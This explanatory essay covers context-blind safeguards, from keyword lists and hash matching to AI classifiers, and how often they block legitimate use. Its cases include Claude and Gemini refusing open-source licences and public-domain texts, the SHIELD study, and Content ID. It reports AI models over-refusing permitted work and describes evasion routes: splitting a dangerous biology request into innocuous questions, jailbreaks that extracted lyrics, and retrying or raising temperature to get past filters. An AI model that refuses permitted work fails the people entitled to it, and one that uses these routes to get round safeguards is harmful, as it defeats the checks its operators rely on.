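# Context-blind safeguards and the legitimate uses they wrongly block

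## What a context-blind safeguard is and how its errors are counted

Social networks, email services and AI companies rely on automated safeguards to block, remove or downgrade content and requests they consider harmful or unlawful. Most of these safeguards judge the text, recording or question itself, with little or no information about where it came from or what someone means to do with it. This works for much of the material, but not when the same words are harmless from one person and harmful from another.

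A manager might send her team a short, routine email about an urgent project deadline, asking them to open the attachment. If a criminal sends the same email with malicious software attached, it is phishing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024) to argue that no AI model can reliably refuse to write phishing emails. The malicious part is in the attachment or on a linked web page, and the model never receives either, so it could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

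Context here means the facts that bear on whether a use is legitimate but may not show in the content. A safeguard that decides without one or more of those facts is context-blind, and it can err by allowing a harmful use or by blocking a legitimate one. Some content can be judged without context. The AI Snake Oil essay gives the example of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor first put non-consensual intimate images in the same class, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person depicted consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nude images is a reasonable tradeoff, but a blanket refusal to write emails is not. A context-blind safeguard can therefore be reasonable, depending largely on how much legitimate use it blocks.

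### The facts that go missing

The missing facts fall into four kinds: provenance, licence, purpose and authority.

Provenance is where content came from and who made or supplied it. Before the 4 July holiday in 2018, the Liberty County Vindicator, a small Texas newspaper, posted the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in twelve parts. Facebook's software blocked one part as hate speech, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Facebook Reportedly Apologizes After Flagging the Declaration of Independence as Hate Speech*. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, Facebook employees reviewed the post, concluded that the algorithm had missed the context of a phrase, and restored it a day later. The software had only the text and not its provenance, so it couldn't recognise a founding document from 1776 as the employees could.

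Two people may upload the same recording of a song when only one of them has paid for a licence, which is permission to use the work. The audio files will be identical, so a filter that checks only the audio can't tell which person has permission. For the same reason, some AI copyright filters stop a model from writing out an open-source licence, even though that text is meant to be copied.

Purpose is what the person wants the content for. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so might someone trying to alter a virus so that antibodies miss it. The subject is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Wybitul also describes how an attacker can exploit this. A model would refuse a direct question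 about modifying a virus to escape the immune system, so the attacker breaks it into a series of mundane questions, like the one about surface proteins, that give the model no apparent reason to refuse.

Authority is whether the person has permission from someone entitled to give it. Breaking into a company's network is a crime unless the company has hired you to do it. Anthropic puts the test this way in its account of the cybersecurity safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

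Provenance and licence are properties of the content, and a record of them can in principle accompany it. Users can state their own purpose and authority in a request, but a dishonest user can write the same words as an honest one.

### What each kind of safeguard has to go on

The oldest and crudest safeguard is the keyword list, which blocks any text containing a forbidden string of letters. A report in the RISKS Digest (April 1996), a forum on computer hazards, described a man who could not register with the internet provider AOL because its indecency filter blocked a string of letters in the name of his home town, Scunthorpe. He registered by spelling it "Sconthorpe". Programmers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem.

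Programmers can fairly easily stop a filter from blocking innocent words that contain rude ones, by making it match only whole words. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach describe a harder problem in *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020). Whether a word is acceptable often depends on the sentence around it and on the speaker, and a word list has no information about either. Lists also go out of date, and people who want to evade one soon work out what is on it.

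A second approach turns each upload into a hash, a short string of data that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for a match in a database of known material. Changing the colour of a single pixel produces a completely different cryptographic hash, so platforms use perceptual hashes instead. These record features such as the corners in an image or the frequencies in a recording, and they survive cropping or a watermark. The Markup (2024) describes two shared databases. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, holds hashes of terrorist material, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service for child abuse images.

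Matching is very good at finding copies. After a gunman live-streamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, people tried to upload the video to Facebook at least 1.5 million times in 24 hours. Facebook automatically blocked about 1.2 million of those copies, according to Gorwa and colleagues, and added hashes of some 800 altered versions to the shared database. But a match establishes only that two files are alike. Facebook has traditionally allowed terrorist imagery when a reputable news organisation shows it or when the person posting it condemns the group, yet the imagery has the same fingerprint in those posts as in a propagandist's. Copyright matching has the same limit, since better fingerprints for finding a song don't help a system decide whether a particular use of it infringes anyone's rights.

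Matching also requires an earlier copy, so for material that nobody has catalogued, operators use classifiers, which are programs trained on labelled examples to sort content into categories. A classifier typically produces a score, and the operator chooses the score that triggers an action. Gorwa and colleagues describe how Facebook's classifier for terrorist content sent most suspicious posts to human reviewers and removed a post outright only at very high scores. The operator can change this threshold, but doing so doesn't give the classifier any information it lacks. YouTube's automated detection of terrorist content removed thousands of videos that activists and civil society groups had uploaded to document atrocities in the Syrian civil war.

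AI companies use classifiers to check the user's request, the language model's answer, or both. Anthropic describes the classifiers on Fable 5 as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces something harmful. When a classifier is triggered, the service may refuse the request or send it to a less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-stage design for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a conversation. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model, and the system combines the results from both stages to decide whether to block. This design is much more sophisticated than a list of banned words and can assess a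 whole conversation, but its evidence still comes mostly from what the user has typed.

The last kind of safeguard is training the language model itself to decline certain requests, without an external filter. Wybitul classes this method as responsive to context because whether the model helps depends partly on how legitimate the request appears. But that appearance depends on the request and the chat history, which an attacker can make up. Anthropic's own testing found a version of this weakness in Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards), which accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. A model that accepts such claims more readily will turn away fewer honest professionals but help more impostors. Training can shift the balance between these errors, but it cannot verify anyone's credentials.

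### Four outcomes and three rates

A filter that either blocks or allows each request can produce four outcomes. It can block a harmful request (a true positive) or let one through (a false negative). It can let through a request that the operator's policy allows (a true negative) or block it (a false positive).

Suppose an AI service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its policy is to allow all the others. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. The 0.5% is about the rate of incorrect refusals that Wybitul gives for Constitutional Classifiers, a filtering system from Anthropic. The other numbers are only for illustration.

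| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 5,099 | about 994,901 | 1,000,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of permitted requests that the filter blocks, here 0.5% (5,000 out of 999,900). Precision is the share of blocked requests that the operator meant to stop, here about 2% (99 out of 5,099). An operator could truthfully advertise that this filter catches 99% of misuse and blocks only one permitted request in 200, even though about 98 of every 100 requests it blocks are ones the operator meant to allow.

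The reason is the base rate, meaning how common harmful requests are among all requests. Here it is one in 10,000. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of harmful requests that the filter catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = (*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

If the base rate rises to one in 100 and the filter stays the same, precision climbs to about 67%, because there are 9,900 correct blocks and 4,950 wrong ones. At a base rate of one in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall about fiftyfold, to roughly 0.01%, for even half of the blocks to be correct. A safeguard against rare and serious misuse can therefore be very accurate by the usual standards even when nearly all the people it blocks have done nothing wrong.

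An average rate also doesn't show who is wrongly blocked. Wybitul estimates that questions about pathogens make up at most 0.85% of queries to an AI model, or 8,500 in a million. If all 5,000 wrong blocks were on those questions, the overall false-positive rate would still be 0.5%, but nearly six in ten questions about pathogens would go unanswered. Real filters are unlikely to be that lopsided, but a biology filter does make most of its mistakes on people asking about biology.

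A filter with 2% precision may still be justified. If each of the 99 harmful requests it blocked could have led to a mass killing, stopping them would matter far more than annoying 5,000 legitimate users. Someone still has to make that comparison, which requires counting both the harmful requests and the legitimate ones that the filter blocks.

### Wrong blocks and intended blocks

Whether a block counts as a false positive depends on the policy, and policies can forbid legitimate work on purpose. Anthropic's system card defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". Fable 5.1's safeguards allow searches for security flaws in source code but block them in compiled binaries, the form in which software runs. Anthropic says this is because attackers more often work from binaries. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search binaries too, but blocking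 them is intended, so it doesn't count as a false positive. Nor does blocking penetration testing, the authorised break-ins that companies pay for, which Fable 5's filter blocks by design.

Collateral blocking covers every block on a legitimate use, including both false positives and blocks that a policy intends because it has no way to tell legitimate users apart. Both kinds can occur within a single subject, such as malware. Anthropic lists taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, so a block there is probably an error. It prohibits developing or debugging malware, as well as techniques for evading security software, though it says that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits.

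Some blocks are deliberate even though Anthropic itself considers them false positives. The company sets its classifiers to block requests it knows are likely benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls the requests blocked this way a safety margin. They include both benign requests and what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests but still blocks a large fraction of them. The definition leaves open whether those blocks count as errors.

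The choice can change the published numbers without changing anything for the people whose requests the filter blocks. In the example of a million requests, suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 wrong blocks were the service's entire traffic in one kind of security work. If the operator rewrites its policy to forbid that work and leaves the filter unchanged, those 2,000 blocks now count as correct. The false-positive rate drops from 0.5% to 0.3%, and precision rises from 2% to 41%.

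Reports can also leave out a whole layer of safeguards. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives an over-refusal rate, the share of benign requests on sensitive subjects that the model declined, of 0% for developers who connect to the model directly and 0.34% on its consumer site. The test covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, but Anthropic ran it without the additional safeguards that it applies in production, including the real-time probes. The 0% therefore measures only the refusals trained into the model, not the classifiers around it. Anthropic measures the classifiers elsewhere in the same document. It sampled cybersecurity traffic, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. This is a fair test for false positives, but searches for flaws in binaries appear in a separate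 chart, where a block counts as a success regardless of who was asking.

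## Open-source licences and public-domain texts stopped by AI copyright filters

AI models and the filters around them have refused to reproduce open-source licences and the works of Charles Dickens. Copyright should be one of the easier cases for a safeguard, because the information needed to tell whether a text may be copied is usually on record. Some of the best-known open-source licences begin by giving everyone permission to copy them, and it takes seconds to look up when Dickens died and confirm that his copyright has expired.

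The companies stop verbatim output mainly for legal reasons. A language model can memorise passages of its training text and reproduce them word for word, and the copyright owner may sue the company that runs the model. Universal Music, Concord, ABKCO and other music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023. According to *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved 'guardrails' in Anthropic AI dispute*, in Music Business Worldwide, they alleged that the company had trained its model Claude on the lyrics of at least 500 songs, and they asked for $150,000 per infringement, which comes to $75 million for 500 songs. The judge later approved an agreement that obliges Anthropic to keep its guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and to build similar ones into future models. The publishers can report failures, which Anthropic must investigate.

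The case is still running. In March 2026 the publishers asked the judge to rule that both the training and Claude's outputs had infringed 499 songs, according to the court-tracking site PayAuthors (*Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic answered in April that users, not the company, cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026). At a hearing in late October the judge complained that she could not get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Another music company, BMG, has its own claim over lyrics in Claude's outputs, with a hearing set for February 2027 (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim*, 2026).

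An effective copyright filter also helps an AI company in court. Three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books, but they did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) attributes this to software that filtered both users' inputs and the model's outputs.

### How a filter recognises copied text

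The simplest filter compares a model's output with an index of known text and stops the output when a match is long enough. Microsoft sells one to companies that build products on language models. When it was released, Microsoft's Shao (2024) described an index of songs, news articles, recipes and "selected web content". The selected web content comes from one website, WebMD. Under Microsoft's published limits, the filter should flag more than 11 words of a song's lyrics, more than 200 characters of a news article, or 40 or more characters of the personal anecdotes that introduce recipes.

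Microsoft lists lyrics and news in the public domain, which are no longer under copyright, as acceptable output. But the filter detects only that the output resembles a text in its index, so someone has to check each text's copyright status before adding it. If the index includes a public-domain text, the filter will block it just as it would block the lyrics of a current hit song.

Anthropic discloses much less about its filter. Its public explanation doesn't give the length of match that triggers a block or the texts it checks against, or confirm that the filter works by matching. The authors' lawsuit could have revealed some of this, but neither side raised the question of which copies the filtering software might use, and the judge didn't address it. Google names its block in its technical documentation but doesn't give a threshold.

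### Licence files that Claude would not write

Most open-source projects include a file called LICENSE, which sets out what other people may do with the code. Two common choices are the GNU General Public License, version 3 (GPLv3), and the AGPLv3, a variant for software that runs over a network. Both licences begin by stating that "Everyone is permitted to copy and distribute verbatim copies of this license document", and the same sentence forbids changing the text. A programmer who adopts one of them therefore needs an exact copy and has permission to make it. Rewording a passage will often get it past a copyright filter, but rewording these licences would break their terms.

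*Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, a September 2025 report by the programmer mccoyb, describes Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, trying to add a GPLv3 file to a project. The agent first tried to download the text from the GNU website, but the site rejected the request because the agent had sent too many. It then started to write out the licence itself, and Anthropic's servers cut it off with the error "Output blocked by content filtering policy". When mccoyb pasted the whole licence into the prompt, Claude wrote the file without trouble. The filter may exempt text that the user has supplied, since there is little point in withholding something the user already has, but this is a guess from one person's experience.

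In January 2026 Chris_Drake reported the same error in *How to turn this off?* (2026). Drake was using Claude Opus 4.5 in Cursor, a code editor that gives access to models from several companies, and found the model stopping more and more often. Drake traced one of the stops to a LICENSE.txt file, and noticed that they always happened when the agent was writing out something it could more sensibly have copied. The first reply attributed the error to Claude's "content safety filters". Drake objected that a licence file had nothing to do with safety, and suspected Cursor until another reply confirmed that the error came directly from Anthropic. In May 2026 freedomben reported in *Tell HN* that Claude had refused to add the AGPLv3 to three separate projects. He had reproduced the block four times, and linked to two earlier reports.

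freedomben wondered whether Anthropic was doing it on purpose, and he wasn't alone. A Reddit user who posted in June 2026 suspected the company of blocking licences that prevent commercial use, as the opening of the post quoted in PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude AI Blocks Copyleft Software Licenses* shows. (The AGPLv3, which the user had wanted, does allow commercial use.) The post reported a test in which the user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the full text of 13 licences. A machine-written news summary, gentic.news' *Anthropic Blocks Claude from Outputting GPL, Apache, 7 Other Licenses*, lists the results. Claude refused eight, including GPLv3, AGPLv3 and Apache 2.0, and wrote out five, including MIT and two versions of BSD. The summary concludes that Anthropic is avoiding copyleft for legal reasons.

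The list doesn't fit that theory very well. Apache 2.0 isn't a copyleft licence, and businesses use it widely because it imposes few conditions. Length is a better explanation. The MIT licence has fewer than 200 words and the other four that passed are also short, while GPLv3 has more than 5,000. A safeguard against long verbatim copying would produce roughly this pattern whatever the licences' terms. The test also weakens a suggestion under mccoyb's post that Anthropic might block licence texts to stop an agent putting the wrong one on a company's private code. That aim would have justified blocking MIT too, and another commenter there had seen Claude Code add an MIT licence to a proprietary project.

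The Reddit test may have involved a different safeguard. In that test, Claude itself declined, with sentences such as "I'm not able to reproduce the full license text verbatim", whereas the programmers received a server error after the model had begun to comply. Anthropic may have two layers that both react to long copying, in which case fixing one would leave the other in place.

Anthropic explains these blocks on a help page, *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, whose wording has not changed since at least 2024. The company says they generally come from its efforts to stop people using Claude to "replicate or regurgitate pre-existing materials", because Claude's purpose is to generate new content. It says the blocks don't reflect a judgment about whether the content is proper. It acknowledges that some users will get the error without trying to replicate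 anything, and calls this frustrating. It also warns that it may suspend people who repeatedly try to extract copyrighted text.

That leaves out the programmer who does want to reproduce an existing text, a licence file, and is entitled to. It is unclear whether Anthropic would count the block as a false positive. It is one if the policy is meant to prevent infringement, but if the policy is that Claude should not reproduce anything that already exists, the filter worked as intended and blocking permitted copying is an accepted side effect.

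These reports run from September 2025 to June 2026 and cover several versions of Claude, so the fault was persistent. It isn't clear whether the models Anthropic has released since still have it. It is also unclear how often the fault occurs, because programmers who get the licence file they asked for have no reason to post about it. Someone working at the keyboard can get around it in a minute by copying the file from the web. It is more of a nuisance for someone who leaves an agent to work alone and returns to find that it stopped at the licence.

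### Gemini's RECITATION stop

Google's Gemini models have a similar safeguard. Each reply to a program's request includes a "finish reason", a code for why the model stopped writing. The code is normally STOP. RECITATION means Google cut the answer off because it resembled existing text.

Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, one version of its reference for programmers, describes recited passages as coming from copyrighted material in the model's training data. The version for cloud customers, which has the same title, defines the reason for a stop more loosely, as content that "may be a recitation from a source", and does not mention copyright. In both versions, an answer can come with citation data that marks where a matching passage begins and ends, gives the address of its source, and has a field for the source's licence. The first version describes this as the licence of a GitHub project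 and says it is required when the citation is for code. The cloud version adds the source's title and publication date.

Google's format thus has room for much of what a person would want to know before deciding whether a passage may be copied. Neither reference states that the filter checks the licence or the date before it stops an answer, and users' experience suggests that knowing the source doesn't help them. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, a user called Halas wanted Gemini to translate or modify pages from his own website. Gemini stopped, and every source in the citation data was a link to that site. Halas asked how he could identify himself as the owner. The reply on Google's forum said there was no way to bypass the behaviour and suggested trying again, adjusting the safety settings, or raising the "temperature", which makes the model's choice of words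 more random.

Martin_Phee, in *RECITATION just started out the blue*, was extracting content from PDFs on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website. He had processed about 24,000 of them, including 3,000 the day before, when the stops suddenly began. For one document, the citation data named a patent application that he wasn't using. He was advised to make his prompt as unusual as possible and, again, to raise the temperature.

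This may work, because a more random choice of words is less likely to match existing text. But someone extracting data from drug documents wants the exact words, so a setting that gets past the filter by making the copy less exact defeats the purpose. Retrying relies on the same randomness. A user in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* found that sending an identical prompt again could produce an answer that got through. If the same request can be refused once and then answered, the filter is reacting to small differences in the output's wording, regardless of whether the person has a right to the text.

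Martin_Phee described the FDA documents as freely available, but they may still be under copyright. US law gives no copyright to what federal employees write as part of their jobs, but the FDA's website also hosts papers that drug companies wrote, and he didn't specify which kind he had. Nearly identical complaints about FDA documents appear in two other threads, and they may well come from the same person.

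The stop has persisted through several generations of Gemini. Daniel, in *finishReason*, runs a legal assistant that summarises contracts, leases and court reports uploaded by users. He reported that Gemini 3 Flash kept stopping partway through its answers, and increasingly often. In one case the prompt contained about 256,000 tokens (fragments of words), and the answer broke off after 347. The reply also lacked a field that his software expected, so the software produced a separate error and the user never learned why the answer had stopped. Daniel's users had supplied the documents, as mccoyb had supplied his licence, but with Gemini this didn't prevent the stop.

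Telling the model about one's rights doesn't work either. *Encountering the finishReason*, another forum post, describes a company that had permission to use its documents. The company said so in the prompt and told Gemini to treat the job as reading scanned text, but the stops continued. Google has a decent reason not to trust such statements, because a pirate could type the same sentence. The company also suggested a whitelist of approved domains, which would let Google check the claim once, outside the prompt.

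Some stops have no plausible connection to copyright. In an older thread, *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION*, users of early Gemini models reported them after asking for a list of 30 cities, the numbers from 1 to 100 in words, and an answer to "What is information security?" Someone transcribing noisy audio found that a long run of "na na na" triggered a stop. One user sorting job descriptions into categories estimated that about 95% of requests failed because copies of the advertisements were on the web. That figure covers one person's task on one older model. Nobody can calculate a rate for Gemini as a whole from such complaints without knowing how many requests succeed, which only Google can count.

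### A test with copyrighted and public-domain texts

A controlled test avoids that problem, because the researchers know what they asked for and whether it was free to copy. *SHIELD* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) ran such a test on eight models, all now out of date. The researchers collected the openings of 50 best-selling books under copyright in most countries and 100 best-selling books not under copyright, and added a further 20 books under copyright in only some countries. They also collected the lyrics of the 100 most-streamed songs on Spotify, all under copyright, and 100 well-known English poems that were not. They checked the copyright status of every text by hand.

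They tested each text with a plain request, such as for the first 100 words of a named book, and with a prompt that gave the model the first 50 words and left it to continue. They counted an answer as a refusal when it contained a stock phrase such as "I apologize". The table shows the share of requests each model refused, averaged over the two methods.

| Model | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books | Copyrighted lyrics | Public-domain poems |
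|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 87% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% | 2.5% | 14.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 3% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 3.5% | 48% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% | 58.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 3.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama 3 | 5% | 4% | 3% | 1.5% |
| Mistral | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for copyrighted and public-domain books at the same rate, so its refusals didn't indicate whether a book was copyrighted. In one example, Claude declined to give the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Dickens published in 1859, because it said the book was copyrighted. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse in a way, since it refused some public-domain books and none of the copyrighted ones. Liu and colleagues concluded that it could not distinguish between the two. GPT-4o distinguished between them best, but it still fulfilled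 about half the requests for copyrighted books.

The amount of text that the models reproduced followed a similar pattern. By the paper's measure of how much of the original an answer contained, GPT-4o reproduced on average 68% of a public-domain poem and 6% of a copyrighted lyric. Claude 3 Haiku reproduced little of either, at 13% and 10%. Llama 3 also treated the two almost alike but reproduced more of both, at 22% and 21%. Low figures can have causes other than refusal. Mistral almost never refused but still reproduced little, probably because it had not memorised the texts.

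Claude's strictness didn't stop every jailbreak either. Liu and colleagues tried 76 of these prompts, which are designed to get a model to break its rules. Most failed, but the most successful attempt on Claude produced about 87% of a song's lyrics. A reader who asked for a passage from Dickens was more likely to be refused than someone who kept trying jailbreaks until one worked.

Liu and colleagues also built a defence that looks up a text's copyright status before deciding whether to refuse. A detector uses a small statistical model of each text in a collection to check whether any long stretch of the prompt or the answer is very likely to come from one of them. If so, a second program searches the web to find out whether that text is under copyright, and stores the result temporarily to avoid repeating the search. The defence then instructs the language model to refuse to copy the text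 if it is copyrighted, while still allowing the model to summarise or discuss it. If the text is in the public domain, the model responds as usual.

With the defence in place, GPT-4o refused every request for the copyrighted books and lyrics, and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 92% of those for the books, up from none. In a smaller check, the defence caused no additional refusals of public-domain texts. But it can only add refusals, so it would not have prevented the ones Claude 3 Haiku already made for such texts. It also led all five commercial models to refuse all 20 books whose copyright status depends on the country. The researchers call it debatable whether a model should supply these books. The answer depends on where the user is, which none of the three steps checks.

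They compared their defence with an earlier method called MemFree, which forces a model to choose different words when it is about to complete a known sequence. When they asked Llama 3 for the opening of the first Harry Potter book with MemFree switched on, it began correctly and then drifted into invented sentences about the Dursleys. For a licence file, this would be worse than a block, because the programmer might not notice that what looked like the GPLv3 contained invented clauses.

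### Showing the licence instead of blocking

In June 2022 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that stores much of the world's open-source code, gave users of its coding assistant, Copilot, the option of blocking any suggestion of 150 characters or more that matched public code. A few months later, in its *Preview* (2022), GitHub conceded that blocking "doesn't address all use cases" and announced a way to show developers where similar code appeared. GitHub (2023) introduced this as "code referencing". Copilot compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of all the public code on the site within 10 to 20 milliseconds. If it finds a match, it shows the developer the matching code, every repository (project folder) that contains it, and each repository's licence.

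Some developers told GitHub that they wanted to know about the original code so they could credit its author. Others preferred to use the existing library instead of a copied fragment. A block helps neither group because it hides the fact that the original exists.

GitHub found that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions matched public code, but the matches were unevenly spread. They almost never occurred inside an existing program, where the surrounding code shapes what Copilot writes, and were far more common in empty or nearly empty files. A new LICENSE file starts out empty, and the only correct way to fill it is with the licence's standard text, so a correct suggestion would be a match.

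The references often don't establish who owns the code. GitHub reported that matching fragments frequently appear in dozens or hundreds of repositories under different and sometimes conflicting licences. In an example from GitHub's documentation, Copilot's version of fizz buzz, a well-known beginners' exercise, matches two files, one under the GPLv3 and one for which GitHub found no licence. The index also leaves out private repositories, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months. A developer who receives the references still has to decide what to do with them, but has more information than someone who receives an error message.

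GitHub has gone further with its autonomous coding agent and dropped the block entirely. Even if a customer has set Copilot to block matches, the agent writes the matching code and marks it in the log with a link to the original, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). An agent that works this way won't halt halfway through a job as Claude Code did, but a customer who asked for a block doesn't get one and has to check the log for matches.

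Microsoft promises to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI services write, provided that they take certain precautions. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lets customers who generate code choose between blocking matches and showing them, as long as they comply with any licence shown, but requires customers who generate open-ended text to block matches. This is probably because code on GitHub often comes with a machine-readable licence, while song lyrics and news articles usually don't. A licence file is hard to classify under these rules because it is prose stored with code.

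### Why copyright status is hard to establish

The companies can fairly argue that they can't simply look up what is free to copy, because copyright varies by country and edition. George Orwell died in 1950, so *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has been in the public domain in Britain since 2021, but it is under copyright in the United States until the end of 2044. An English translation of the *Odyssey* published last year is under copyright even though the original is not, and a user who asks for the opening lines may not specify a translation. More works enter the public domain every January, so any list of them needs yearly updates. Liu and colleagues could check 370 texts by hand, but a commercial filter has to handle any text its users request.

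When a company can't tell which texts are safe, it is also cheaper to block them all. If one in every 10,000 long matches it let through led to a $150,000 claim, the expected cost would be $15 per match, far more than it earns from a typical request. Wrongly blocking a user costs it almost nothing unless enough users leave, as freedomben said he was starting to do.

This reasoning applies much better to novels and songs than to licence files. A few dozen licences cover nearly all open-source projects. Their wording is fixed and public, and the GPLv3 and AGPLv3 permit copying of their text in every country. Anthropic could keep a list of the standard texts and exempt exact copies of them, at almost no legal risk. The agreement with the music publishers wouldn't prevent this, because it concerns their lyrics. Halas's translation is a harder problem, because Google would first have to establish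 that he owns the site.

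## YouTube's Content ID and lawful uses of music and film

YouTube publishes more about its copyright filter, Content ID, than AI companies do about their own filters. It has used Content ID since 2007 to find copyrighted music and film in uploaded videos. In 2025 Content ID made about 2.5 billion claims, or notices that a video contains somebody's work, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders can dispute these claims, and YouTube counts the disputes and their outcomes.

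### From reference file to takedown notice

YouTube gives Content ID only to approved rightsholders with large catalogues, such as film studios, record labels and the collecting societies that gather royalties for composers. In 2025, 7,626 of them had access and 4,454 used it. Everyone else has to use simpler tools, such as a web form for requesting a removal, yet Content ID accounted for more than 99% of all copyright actions on the site.

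A rightsholder gives YouTube a copy of the song or film, called a reference file, along with its title and details of who owns which rights in which countries. YouTube turns the file into a fingerprint and scans uploads for matches. A match normally produces a claim with no human involved. In its first Copyright Transparency Report, YouTube (2021) said that more than 99% of Content ID claims were automatic. Rightsholders made the rest by hand, on videos that the scan had missed.

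The rightsholder also decides in advance whether to block a matching video, monetise it by collecting the advertising money, or leave it alone and track how many people watch. The choice can differ by country. In 2025 rightsholders chose to monetise more than 90% of claims, and by the end of 2024 YouTube had paid them over $12 billion through the system. A wrong claim therefore usually costs the uploader money but leaves the video up.

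Shorts, YouTube's vertical videos, are an exception. YouTube blocks any Short of one to three minutes that has an active claim, even if the rightsholder only wanted the advertising money, according to its *Learn about Content ID claims*.

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it, but the dispute goes to the claimant, not YouTube. The claimant has 30 days to release or uphold the claim, or it expires. If the claimant upholds it, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days (it was 30 in 2021) to release the claim or send YouTube a takedown notice, a formal demand under copyright law. If the notice is valid, YouTube removes the video and puts a strike on the uploader's account, and three strikes can close the account.

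The uploader's last option is to file a counter-notification. YouTube then restores the video unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has gone to court. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached this stage, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit. YouTube never decides who is right about the copyright, explaining that it isn't a court and has no way of knowing whether someone has a licence.

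### Where a match goes wrong

A recording of classical music involves two rights: one in the composition, which in Europe lasts until 70 years after the composer's death, and one in the recorded performance, which has its own term. Anyone may play Bach, who died in 1750, but that doesn't allow them to copy Sony's recording of somebody else playing Bach. A filter therefore has to tell an uploader's own performance from Sony's recording.

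In September 2018 the pianist James Rhodes posted to Facebook a 71-second video of himself playing part of Bach's first Partita. Facebook's matching system, which is similar to YouTube's, wrongly identified the performance as Sony Music's and muted 47 seconds of it, according to NPR's *Europe's Copyright Reforms Are More Than (Just) A Boring Policy Change* (2018). Rhodes disputed the claim, explaining that it was his own performance and that Bach had been dead for 300 years. Sony rejected this, according to *Sony Finally Admits It Doesn't Own Bach*, published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The sound came back about five days later, after Rhodes had complained on Twitter and emailed senior people at Sony.

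Lebrecht (2017), in *Sony are hassling Youtube users*, reported that Sony had blocked 90 seconds of a YouTube video of Valentina Lisitsa playing Bach's second Partita, identifying it as a recording by Glenn Gould. Sony had also made a claim on a new video of the Korean pianist Hai-Kyung Suh playing Mozart, identifying it as the work of Lili Kraus, who died in 1986.

People who upload pirated material shift the pitch of the sound or flip the picture to avoid a match, so a fingerprint has to tolerate some differences. But two pianists playing the same notes on similar instruments will also sound fairly alike. The more disguised copies a system is set to catch, the more likely it is to mistake one pianist's recording for another's.

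Better matching would have helped Rhodes but not Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor. Kaiser was putting old recordings online for teaching, all first released before 1963 and therefore in the public domain in Germany. Less than three minutes after he uploaded a video about the project, Content ID claimed it over a 1962 recording of a piece by the 17th-century composer Biber. Kaiser then opened a test account and received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, and on a 1961 Berlin Philharmonic recording of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube's Content-ID Flags Music Prof's Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*.

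Content ID may have identified these recordings correctly, but their copyright had expired, and a fingerprint doesn't contain that information. Kaiser got all but two of the claims lifted. The videos stayed online throughout, but even after he won, he couldn't put them back under the free licence he had intended, which would have let other teachers reuse them.

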